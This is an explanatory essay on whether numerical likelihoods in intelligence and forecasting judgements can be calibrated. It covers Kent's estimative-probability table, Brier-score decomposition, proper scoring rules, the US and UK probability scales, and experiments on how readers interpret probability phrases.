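# Whether numerical confidence levels in estimative judgements can be calibrated

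## What is an estimative judgement, and when is its number calibrated?

An estimative judgement is a conclusion about something unknown or not yet decided, inferred from incomplete evidence. Intelligence analysts write such judgements about foreign governments, forecasters write them about elections and rain, and AI developers write them about whether a new model could cause a catastrophe. They usually express their uncertainty with a phrase such as "likely" or a percentage. Forecasting researchers call such percentages calibrated when they match how often the judgements prove true, so that over many judgements marked 70 per cent, about 70 per cent prove true.

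*Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent's 1964 article for his colleagues in US intelligence, begins with an officer reporting on a photo reconnaissance flight. The officer first reports a new airfield whose longest runway is 10,000 feet. This is about as close to plain fact as intelligence comes, since the camera recorded what was on the ground. He then says that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. Somebody knows whether that is true, but the officer has to infer it. He has seen only military aircraft there, many of them in protected parking bays, and support buildings like those at known military fields. Kent put the strength of this evidence at about 90 per cent. Finally, the officer says that the country could easily lengthen the runways and make the field one of its strategic bases, and that sooner or later it probably will. He has almost no evidence for this, and there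 may not even be a fact to discover yet, because the government may not have decided.

The runway's length is a fact, while statements about the airfield's purpose and future are estimative judgements. The one about purpose shows that an estimative judgement need not be a forecast. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, sorted 3,881 judgements from a Canadian government unit and found that a quarter were explanations, for example of what probably caused a past event. Another 15 per cent were conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". The unit put numbers only on unconditional forecasts, so a large share of its analysts' judgements was never scored.

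Kent also thought that some matters can't be given odds. For those he wanted the word "possible" used without modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct". For everything else he proposed a short table of odds.

### Three things called "confidence"

In everyday speech, confidence means likelihood, the probability that someone gives to a judgement being true. *Looking at the Fine Print*, Saylor Academy's commentary on a US National Intelligence Estimate, gives the example of someone who is "highly confident" that New England will win the Super Bowl, which means they think a win is very likely.

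In intelligence agencies, analytic confidence instead means how sound the author thinks the basis for a stated likelihood is, and analysts usually give it as low, moderate or high. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules for US agencies from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), ties confidence to the logic and evidence under the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. It also forbids authors to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Two judgements can have the same likelihood but different confidence. For example, a newly minted coin and a bent coin that nobody has tossed may both get 50 per cent for heads, but confidence is higher for the minted coin because long experience with coins supports the figure. The figure for the bent coin rests on ignorance, and twenty tosses could change it a lot.

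Probability and confidence still constrain each other. A paper from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI released in 2024, calls them "separate but not separable" and illustrates this with two invented countries. An analyst can sensibly write, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. But it makes no sense to write, with low confidence, that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because an analyst who distrusts the evidence that much has no grounds for near-certainty.

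Statisticians use the word "confidence" in a third sense. A confidence interval is a range around a measured value, built by a procedure meant to contain the true value in a stated share of uses, often 95 per cent. According to the National Intelligence University, intelligence analysts first took the word from statistics. In the 1950s they attached degrees of confidence to estimated figures, such as Soviet production statistics, much as a statistician attaches a margin of error. Later they applied the word to judgements that had no sampling procedure behind them. Even for measured values, the stated share can be badly wrong, because an interval covers only the errors that its procedure allows for. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, cite a historical study of physical constants such as the speed of light, in which the true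 values consistently lay outside the 98 per cent intervals that physicists had published.

Calibration applies directly to likelihoods, and also to intervals, because one can count how often they contain the true value. It does not apply to "moderate confidence" as such, because the phrase does not specify what share of judgements should come true.

### Calibration and discrimination

A set of judgements is calibrated when the stated likelihoods match observed frequencies at every value the author uses, so that about 70 per cent of the judgements marked 70 prove true, about 20 per cent of those marked 20, and so on. Discrimination is how well the stated likelihoods separate what happens from what does not, and an author can have either property without the other.

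*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses the example of a hypothetical climate in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100 per cent before each wet day and 0 per cent before each dry one. Another says 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, the second because it rains on half of the days marked 50 per cent, but only the first forecaster's numbers help someone decide when to carry an umbrella.

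The forecaster who keeps saying 50 per cent is stating the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs. A forecaster can be calibrated this way whatever the base rate is. If three in ten ceasefires of some kind collapse within a year, an analyst who writes "30 per cent" under every one of them will be calibrated, but nobody will learn from her which ceasefires are more likely to collapse. She does need to know the base rate. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, pointed out that a weather forecaster does not know how often it will rain in the coming period and has to estimate this from climate records. But looking up a record takes much less skill than judging in which cases the event is more likely.

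A forecaster can be calibrated even without the record. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 theorem by Foster and Rakesh Vohra, which proves that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the weather does. The method randomises some of the forecasts and uses no knowledge of meteorology. Foster and Hart conclude that calibration alone should not serve as a test of expertise, and *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) starts from the same premise. Calibration is still useful, because someone who has to act on a 70 per cent forecast needs events given that probability to happen about 70 per cent of the time.

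Foster and Hart divide forecasting into two jobs, sorting cases into bins and labelling each bin with a number that applies to every case in it. The sorting shows how much the forecaster knows about the subject. Suppose a third forecaster in the toy climate says 75 per cent before every wet day and 25 per cent before every dry one. She sorts the days perfectly, but her labels are wrong because it always rains after a 75 and never after a 25. Anyone with her record can correct the labels by replacing each stated number with the frequency that actually followed it. If it rained on 40 per cent of the days marked 70, for example, the 70 becomes 40. Foster and Hart prove that this also works in real time, using only the frequency on earlier days with the same forecast. Relabelling can't fix bad sorting, because wet and dry days in the same bin would still get the same number.

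### The Brier score and its three parts

The usual way to grade both jobs at once is the score that Brier proposed for the US Weather Bureau. In its modern form it is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of judgements, pᵢ is the probability stated for judgement i, and yᵢ is 1 if that judgement proved true and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect record scores 0, a record of certainties that all proved false scores 1, and someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his figures run from 0 to 2.)

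An imaginary analyst makes 20 judgements. She gives ten of them 90 per cent, and eight of those prove true. She gives the other ten 30 per cent, and two of those prove true. At 90 per cent, each true judgement adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to her total and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the ten add 8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.70. At 30 per cent, each true judgement adds 0.49 and each false one adds 0.09, so these ten also add 1.70. Dividing the total of 3.40 by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.17.

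That figure does not reveal what she did well or badly. For that, researchers split it, and Mandel and Barnes give the standard form:

Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

Outcome variance is o(1 − o), where o is the share of all judgements that proved true. Half of hers did, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It depends on the questions, and she has no influence on it. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, averaged over the judgements. Her judgements in the two groups came true 80 and 20 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent overall, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and its frequency, averaged in the same way. She was ten points too high in both groups, which gives 0.1² = 0.01. Outcome variance minus discrimination plus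 calibration error is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.17, as before.

Two of the other forecasters who face the same 20 questions sort the cases exactly as she does but use different labels.

| Forecaster | Stated likelihoods | Outcome variance | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The analyst | 90% and 30% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Same sorting, corrected labels | 80% and 20% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
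| Same sorting, extreme labels | 100% and 0% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Base rate every time | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has the worst score in the table. Even the reckless forecaster, who gives only probabilities of 0% or 100%, scores better, because sorting likely events from unlikely ones improves the score more than the miscalibrated probabilities worsen it.

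A Brier score is hard to interpret on its own, though, because outcome variance differs so much between sets of questions. If an event occurs in one case in ten, a forecaster who always says 10 per cent scores 0.09, which looks better than our analyst's 0.17 even though the forecaster doesn't discriminate between cases at all. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows the problem with simulated medical predictions. A model whose risk estimates were ten points too high had a median score of 0.064 on one set of cases, while a model whose estimates were all exactly right had 0.167 on another. A low score therefore doesn't prove calibration, and scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

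### Why honesty is the best policy under such a score

Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system", that is, choosing the forecast that would score well over the one they believed. His score leaves them nothing to gain by it. Suppose an analyst believes that a judgement has probability q of being true, and writes p. By her own lights the penalty she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

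The number she writes down does not affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so her expected penalty is lowest when she writes down what she believes. A scoring rule is proper if no forecaster can lower her expected penalty by departing from her true belief, and strictly proper if every departure raises it. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the general theory.

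Many reasonable-looking scoring rules don't reward analysts for reporting what they believe. One such rule penalises the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square. An analyst who believes an event is 70 per cent likely and reports a probability of p then expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, which is 0.7 − 0.4p. This falls as p rises, so her best move is to write 100 per cent. An agency that graded its analysts this way would train them to overstate their confidence.

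A proper scoring rule penalises small misstatements only slightly. Hoessly shows that misstating a probability by e adds e² to the average penalty, so an error of ten percentage points adds 0.01 and an error of two points adds 0.0004. The incentive to report honestly also assumes that somebody keeps score and that the analyst cares about her average. If she fears one embarrassing miss more than a mediocre record, she still has a reason to misstate her probabilities.

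Forecasters' rankings also depend on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. The reckless forecaster in the table four times gave zero probability to the outcome that occurred, so his score is infinite and he drops from third place to last. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding which mistakes matter, and for judgements about disasters the treatment of "0 per cent" matters a great deal.

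### How many judgements a test needs

Even if an analyst's 90 per cent judgements come true nine times in ten in the long run, the share that come true in any finite batch will vary by chance. The standard deviation of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is 0.9 and n is the number of judgements in the batch. In about 95 batches out of 100, the share falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p. That range is about 13 percentage points either way for 20 judgements and about 6 for 100. Narrowing it to 3 points either way takes nearly 400 judgements.

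A calibrated analyst who makes 20 judgements at "90 per cent" will see at least 16 come true in about 96 batches out of 100. A colleague whose "90 per cent" judgements come true only 80 per cent of the time is wrong twice as often as he says, yet he will also get at least 16 right in about 63 batches out of 100. A test on 20 judgements will therefore usually fail to detect his overconfidence. With 100 judgements, a calibrated analyst can expect about 84 to 96 to come true, and the colleague will fall outside that range roughly four times in five.

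Real collections often contain few forecasts at a given probability. When Lehner and colleagues had reviewers assign probabilities to the wording of published intelligence forecasts, 15 events received a probability of 60 per cent. Seven occurred, against an expected nine. A perfectly calibrated source could easily produce this 13-point gap, because the standard deviation for a group of that size is nearly two events.

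Calibration is harder to test when forecasters use finer numbers. Bröcker (2020), in *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, observes that calibration requires forecasts to match outcomes at every value a forecaster might state. An analyst who writes 71, 73 and 76 per cent on different days may never use the same value twice, which would leave no frequency to compare with any of them. The tester has to pool neighbouring values or add up deviations across the whole scale, as Bröcker does. The amount of data needed also depends on the kind of error the tester is looking for. In one simulation in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015), tests of calibration performed well with 50 forecasts, but in another they had little power at 50 and became satisfactory only at 200.

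All these figures apply only if the judgements succeed or fail independently. Twenty judgements that all depend on whether one ceasefire holds provide much less evidence about calibration than twenty independent ones.

Calibration is a property of a set of judgements, not of a single one. If an analyst is calibrated, one in ten of the events she rates at 90 per cent will not happen, so one such miss does not show that her number was wrong. If the event does happen, someone who said 60 per cent can claim the same success. A single outcome can refute only a judgement of 0 or 100 per cent. Lehner and colleagues therefore recommend a critical review of the reasoning when one forecast goes wrong, and use calibration to decide how far to trust the source next time.

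Whether an analyst is calibrated therefore depends on which set of judgements is counted, and the right set is not always obvious. Suppose an analyst says 70 per cent on 50 economic questions, of which 45 turn out true, and 70 per cent on 50 military questions, of which 25 do. She is calibrated over the full hundred, but a general who reads only her military judgements will find that half of them are true. For some judgements, such as those about a catastrophe that has never happened, there may be no set to count.

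### The decorative number

A percentage can be miscalibrated and still useful, as the analyst with 90 and 30 per cent shows. A percentage is decorative, meaning that it carries no information, if no outcome could test it or if its author could change it without making it less accurate or affecting any decision.

The easiest sign that a judgement's number cannot be calibrated is that nothing could settle whether the judgement was true. A US estimate of 2007 judged that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. The reviewers who worked with Lehner and colleagues read this as a likelihood of 70 to 85 per cent that outside actors would not be a major driver, so the odds were fairly clear. But when two experts later checked what had happened, one called the judgement definitely false and the other could not answer. The phrase "major driver" was too vague, and stating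 the likelihood as exactly 82 per cent would not have fixed that. This problem is common even where analysts use numbers. Mandel and Barnes could not assign a clear outcome to about a fifth of the numbered forecasts they examined.

Another sign that a number is empty is that it stays the same whatever evidence arrives. ODNI asks authors to identify, where appropriate, the indicators that would alter a judgement, and it is also useful to ask what an author would have to learn to move a percentage to 50. The National Intelligence University suspected a similar problem with the verbal labels for analytic confidence, because most products appeared to default to "moderate", though this was an impression rather than a count. A number can also stay the same because nothing relevant has happened.

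A more mechanical check is to round every stated percentage to the nearest ten and score the record again. If the score does not get worse, the last digit added no useful information. For any one value, the difference is almost impossible to see. Rounding a correct 72 to 70 adds 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, and it would take about 2,000 judgements at that value to tell the two apart by counting outcomes. Kent met the same problem when he first tried to divide the scale into eleven grades. He decided that the distinctions between neighbouring grades were "unjustifiably sharp" given the quality of the data, and cut the grades to five. But the check misleads near the ends of the scale. Rounding 1 per cent down to zero barely changes a Brier score, yet for a disaster, the difference between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent is a factor of ten in expected harm.

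Whether a percentage is worth refining depends on the decision it informs. Suppose that a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L. On average, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. If evacuating an embassy costs a tenth of what would be lost by staying through an attack, the threshold is 10 per cent. Moving the estimate from 8 to 12 per cent would then change the ambassador's decision, but moving it from 60 to 65 would not. An author can ask the reader where the threshold is before refining the number. If the reader would do the same at 5 per cent as at 95, the number doesn't help with the decision, however carefully the author worked it out.

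## How did intelligence agencies tie words to percentages?

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies had to judge whether the Soviet Union and its satellites would attack Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Moscow. The CIA's Office of National Estimates drafted their answer as a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for the most senior officials. Its key conclusion was that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". About twenty experts had worked over the draft, and a committee of the agencies had approved the wording.

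A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent, then the office's deputy director, what odds "serious possibility" meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed to the sentence, what they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the Board had only seemed to agree over the previous five months.

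The attack never came. A Board member who had meant 20 per cent would have received a Brier penalty of 0.04, Kent 0.42, and the member who had meant 80 per cent 0.64, although all of them had endorsed the same wording. Even a hundred such estimates could not have shown whether the Board was calibrated, because nobody had recorded what likelihood the words stood for.

Kent's first remedy was to state the odds. *Beacon and Warning*, Scoblic's study of Kent's career, quotes a 1953 memo in which Kent urged estimators to write "two-to-one" or "five-to-one" in place of phrases such as "good chance" and "real possibility". When a colleague objected that this would make the CIA sound like a bookmaker's shop, Kent replied that he would "rather be a bookie than a goddamn poet".

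### Kent's table and its opponents

Kent also worked with Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, on a compromise that kept the words and gave each a numerical meaning. Their first version had eleven grades and started from phrases, which they then tried to match with odds. Kent found eleven grades too fine for the data and doubted that readers would distinguish adjacent phrases, so they started again from the numbers and kept five grades.

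| Phrase | Likelihood | Margin, in points | Resulting range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 | 2–12% |

If "there will probably be a coup" means a 75 per cent chance of one, then "there will probably not be a coup" should mean a 25 per cent chance, but the lower half of Kent's table gives 30. Yet in a note to readers directly below the table, Kent explained that "unlikely", which he listed as a synonym of "probably not", meant a chance of about one in four. His example was Castro trying to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane. Kent did not explain the slip, though it would seldom have misled anyone because both figures fall inside the same band.

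Kent did see a different problem with that band. An analyst who wants to warn of a 30 per cent chance of something dangerous can follow the table correctly by writing "unlikely" and still sound more dismissive than she means to. His only advice was to use a few more words.

Synonyms also caused trouble when analysts combined them. Kent treated "we believe" as equivalent to "probable", and analysts often wrote "we believe it is likely that". Taken literally, this multiplies 75 per cent by 75 per cent, so a phrase added out of modesty would lower the estimate from 75 to about 56 per cent. Kent ruled that only "likely" should count. But he could not enforce such rulings, because no drafter would tell the director of the CIA that a phrase the director had just written was not on the list.

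Some colleagues pinned the table to their office walls, and a few wanted to print it inside the back cover of every estimate. Others laughed at it. Kent called his serious opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One poet told him he was really behaving like a sociologist, using artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision". The poets also wanted to keep expressions such as "may well" for cases where the evidence did not support "probably" but the writer wanted to convey a hunch. Kent thought this let writers quote odds while denying that they had.

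The poets' better argument, which Kent accepted, was that many readers are poets too. A writer can carefully choose "probable" to mean 75 per cent, but this doesn't help if the reader has never seen the table and takes the word in its everyday sense. Kent said he deplored this but had no answer to it. Much later, psychologists began to test whether a table can change what readers understand.

Both sides still had to deal with matters on which nobody could honestly give odds, and Kent reserved an unmodified "possible" for these. He compared the word to saying that any of ten horses at the starting gate could win, including the one with three legs. He meant it to alert readers to something important enough to plan for. Such a warning is reasonable, but no outcome can count against it. Photo-interpreters in the intelligence agencies already used the word differently. They called a building a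 "possible" missile site when the evidence favoured that reading over the alternatives, which Kent would have called "probable", and their "probable" was close to his "almost certain".

Customers often refused to accept that a matter could not be estimated. Kent describes a planner who demands the number and type of missiles China would have in mid-1970, and says he will ask somebody who knows less if the analysts will not tell him. The analysts gave in, but labelled their figures as assumptions for planning. They overprinted a warning in red on one set of tables, which showed how a country might divide nuclear material among weapons that did not exist yet, in case somebody separated the numbers from the caveats.

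### What the words meant to the people who used them

The best-known example of a misread phrase comes from 1961, when President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. They reported that it had a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible for the phrase later said that he had meant odds of about three to one against. Kennedy approved the landing, and it failed within days. The evidence for what the officer meant is his own recollection after the failure, and nobody can know whether "25 per cent" would have changed Kennedy's mind, but he could read "fair chance" to mean that the plan was a reasonable bet.

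Kent's evidence for his worry came from a handful of colleagues and one startled official. The next article in the same journal, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts saw 41 expressions without context and gave each a probability from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, or marked it as impossible to quantify. The policy officers answered a shorter version. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70 per cent of the answers lay within ten points of the most common one.

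Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed, including "probably", "likely", "unlikely" and "almost certainly". Analysts most often put "probably" at about 75 per cent, and nine in ten of them were within ten points of that. Kent's table therefore roughly matched existing usage for high probabilities, although Wark's analysts most often put "probably not" at 20 per cent, well below Kent's 30.

Respondents disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant, as Kent would have expected. The most common answer was 60 per cent among analysts and 70 per cent among policy officers, but only about half of each group came within ten points of its most common answer, and the main body of answers ranged from 25 to 95 per cent. Respondents also disagreed about "we believe", which Kent treated as a synonym for "probable", and about "possibly". Kent wanted "possible" and related words to carry no odds, but fewer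 than a fifth of respondents declined to give "possibly" a number. The most common choice was 50 per cent, so readers may well take the word to mean an even chance.

Only one of the 303 respondents rejected numerical equivalents for every phrase, but Wark suspected that people who disliked the idea had not returned the form. He also had little control over the conditions in which people filled it in. His test of consensus was lenient, because two people could both be within ten points of 70 per cent if one meant 60 and the other 80. Still, the survey showed that the looseness was concentrated in certain phrases, so an agency could remove much of it by dropping "serious possibility" and keeping "probably".

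In practice, analysts kept using whatever words they liked. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, examined 50 estimative words in the key judgements of estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s and found little consistency across the decades. She took 20 estimates from each decade, 120 in all, according to *Saying One Thing And Doing Another* (2008), a blog post about her thesis. Among the words that express odds, analysts relied almost entirely on "probably" and "likely". But the most common estimative word by far was "will" (as in "X will happen"), which appeared 717 times.

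Kesselman objected that intelligence should never deal in complete certainty. Wark's respondents had read "will" as 100 per cent, and nine in ten of them would go no lower than 90 per cent. If a scorer treats "will" as 100 per cent, every such forecast that fails to come true receives the maximum Brier penalty. The analysts may have meant something weaker, such as "we see no serious alternative", but readers could not tell from the estimates.

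### The American and British scales

By the time Kesselman finished her thesis, US estimates had begun to print an ordered list of approved phrases, from "remote" to "almost certainly", without numbers. ODNI added percentages in the directive on analytic standards it signed in January 2015. British Defence Intelligence's *communicating probability* (2023) traces the UK's equivalent, the Probability Yardstick, to work in that service in the early 2000s. The current version is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets standards for analysts across the British agencies.

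| US phrases | US range | UK phrase | UK range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | about 55–75% |
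| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

American analysts must use one of the two sets of phrases, and ODNI strongly discourages them from mixing the sets in a single product. British analysts may depart from the Yardstick, but under the UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards* they should explain what any other wording means.

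The US bands meet at their edges, so an analyst who thinks the likelihood is exactly 20 per cent can choose either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British bands have gaps of about five points, which Defence Intelligence says are there to avoid a false impression of accuracy. The gaps also stop two analysts who differ by a single point near a boundary from choosing different words for the same judgement. An analyst at 22 per cent has to decide whether she is closer to 20 or to 25, but that takes little effort. The gap in the middle is odder, because "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50 per cent and "likely" begins at about 55, which leaves British analysts without a phrase for an even chance.

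The US scale is symmetrical, unlike the British one. On the US scale, if an attack is "likely" (55 to 80 per cent), its absence is "unlikely" (20 to 45 per cent), so an analyst can state the judgement either way without changing its meaning. On the British scale, an attack with a 60 per cent chance is "likely" and its absence, at 40 per cent, is a "realistic possibility". If the chance of an attack rises to 70 per cent, the attack is still "likely", but its absence becomes "unlikely".

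The unequal widths affect what a test of calibration can show. A scorer has to call US analysts calibrated whether their "likely" judgements come true 56 or 79 per cent of the time, because both figures fall within the band. A reader would want to treat those two groups of analysts very differently. The band for "roughly even chance" is only ten points wide and much easier to miss.

The bands at the ends of the scale are the coarsest in proportion, although the US ones are only four points wide. An event at 5 per cent is five times as probable as one at 1 per cent, yet US analysts call both "remote". The top of the US "likely" band, by contrast, is less than one and a half times its bottom. The British "remote chance" has no lower limit above zero, so it covers both one chance in twenty and one in a million. In the next band up, an American analyst would have to use "very unlikely" for a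 17 per cent chance, which is the risk of being shot in Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Such coarse bands do little harm in most political forecasts, but they matter a great deal in forecasts of disasters.

Neither country appears to have changed its bands recently. The UK government issued its text in March 2025 and had published no update by June 2026. Technical amendments to the US directive cover annual training and the ombuds office that hears complaints about analysis. In 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency still referred its analysts to the directive in new guidance on judging an enemy's will to fight, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*.

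In an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst proposes four bands instead of seven. The analyst, who has edited thousands of assessments, recalls that only a tiny percentage used the official framework and that colleagues sat through debates about whether something was "likely" or "very likely". This is one person's recollection without a count behind it, but if it is right, "likely" is no better defined in many US products than it was in 1951. One of the proposed bands would define "possible" as 30 to 50 per cent, although Kent wanted to keep that word free of odds.

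### Do readers follow the table?

A table that ties words to percentages can define what an author meant, so that a scorer can later compare the judgement with the outcome, even if the reader doesn't know the table exists. It can also change how readers understand the words, but this is much harder to achieve.

The UK government chose its phrases and ranges to match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible, but this match seems doubtful for "realistic possibility", which British analysts must use for 40 to just under 50 per cent. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski describes an online quiz in which people gave percentages for common probability phrases. Their answers varied most for "realistic possibility". Ministers and generals might answer differently from people who take an online quiz, but the result is much like Wark's finding on "serious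 possibility".

Training may help. The blogger who described Kesselman's thesis taught intelligence analysis at Mercyhurst, a college in Pennsylvania, and asked 18 students to put numbers on the phrases printed in US estimates. Some individuals were far off, but the averages rose in fairly even steps from "remote" to "almost certainly". He credited the college's constant drilling in those words. The group was small, and there was no untrained group for comparison. Averages can also hide disagreement. The 1951 Board's two extremes, for example, were 20 and 80 per cent, which average 50.

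Climate scientists have the same problem with a much larger audience. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10 per cent and "unlikely" for those below 33. In an experiment published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked 25 groups of people in 24 countries to read sentences from IPCC reports and give their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability that each sentence conveyed. Participants who could consult the official table still placed the phrases closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, reading "very unlikely" as more probable and "very likely" as less probable than the scientists meant. Others saw the numerical range printed beside the phrase in the sentence. Across 17 languages, their estimates were closer to the official meanings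 and separated the phrases more clearly.

A later online experiment with 924 participants tested several ways of presenting the US intelligence scale. One group read sentences with the percentage range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Another could click to open the full table in a new window, a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the phrase, and a control group saw no numbers. Readers' interpretations matched the official scale 66 per cent of the time with the bracketed range, against 32 per cent in the control group. Neither the linked table nor the mouse-over range made a substantial difference.

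Psychologists have also tried to build scales from what readers already take the words to mean. On two such scales for climate reports, "very unlikely" means 0 to 15 per cent, while "unlikely" means 15 to 40 per cent on one and 15 to 45 on the other. Readers have less to learn because the official meanings are close to the ordinary ones. But readers differ, and someone who takes "unlikely" to mean 5 per cent will still misread a scale based on other people's interpretations.

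ODNI requires the approved phrases but does not require authors to print the percentages next to them. British analysts also write the words and explain them with a separate chart of the Yardstick. The UK government prefers words because most judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent might suggest more precision than the evidence supports. A range in brackets, such as "likely (55–75%)", would largely meet that concern because it shows how imprecise the judgement is.

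## What is a stated percentage supposed to rest on?

A reader can see from a range in brackets which likelihood the analyst has in mind, but not how she arrived at it. If one analyst writes 60 per cent after counting past cases and weighing a new report against them, and another writes it because 60 felt about right, a reader can check only the first analyst's reasoning.

The checkable method starts from a base rate and adjusts it for evidence. Suppose a government has massed troops on a neighbour's border, and an analyst has to judge whether it will attack this year. (The figures are invented.) She finds that 20 per cent of past build-ups like this led to an attack. Then a satellite photographs field hospitals close to the border. She thinks she would see these in 60 per cent of build-ups that end in an attack and in 10 per cent of those that turn out to be exercises or bluffs. Out of 100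 build-ups, 20 would end in an attack, and 12 of those would have field hospitals. The other 80 would end peacefully, and 8 of those would have them too. That makes 20 build-ups with field hospitals, of which 12 end in an attack, so her estimate rises from 20 to 60 per cent.

Odds make the sum shorter:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the judgement is true than if it is false. Here it is 60/10 = 6. A base rate of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by six gives 6 to 4, or 60 per cent.

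A reader who knows that the 60 per cent came from a starting probability of 20 per cent and a likelihood ratio of six can check it. A retired officer might object that armies take field hospitals on most large exercises, so the ratio is nearer two. The odds would then be 2 to 4, and the estimate would drop to 33 per cent. Nobody has counted field hospitals, so the analyst's six was a judgement too. Writing it down doesn't make it sounder, but it lets the officer see which number he disagrees with and how much it affects the estimate.

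*Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser (2012), examined 379 declassified US National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 16 used numbers to express a probability, even counting loose expressions such as "close to even".

### Which past cases count

The base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases the analyst compares the new one to. In the invented example, she could have chosen at least three reference classes.

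| Reference class | Base rate of attack | After the field hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All border disputes in the region | 5% | 24% |
| Disputes with a troop build-up | 20% | 60% |
| This government's own build-ups | 40% (2 of 5) | 80% |

Part of this disagreement comes from overlooking the troop build-up. An analyst who starts from all border disputes still has to count it as evidence. If build-ups are about five times as common in disputes that end in an attack as in those that do not, this one raises her estimate from 5 per cent to roughly 20, and the field hospitals then raise it to about 60, as before. The opposite mistake is to start from past build-ups and then count the current build-up again as evidence.

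The gap between 60 and 80 is harder to close. The government's own record is the closest match to the present case, but it covers only five build-ups. A government that attacks after one build-up in five on average would still attack after two or more of five build-ups about a quarter of the time. The likelihood ratio may also differ between classes, for instance if this army always takes its hospitals on exercises.

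The Good Judgment Project, a research team, trained volunteer forecasters to consider several reference classes before turning to the details of a case, and to average their estimates when they had several for the same event (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). Averaging the 20 and 40 per cent gives a base rate of 30, which the field hospitals raise to 72. This is a compromise between two defensible answers, and an honest author would show both.

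### Low, moderate and high confidence

Agencies usually reduce all this to a label for analytic confidence. The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme defined three levels in a passage that Friedman and Zeckhauser quote. High confidence meant the judgement rested on high-quality information. Moderate confidence generally meant the information was plausible and came from credible sources, but was not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence meant the information was "too fragmented or poorly corroborated" for solid inferences.

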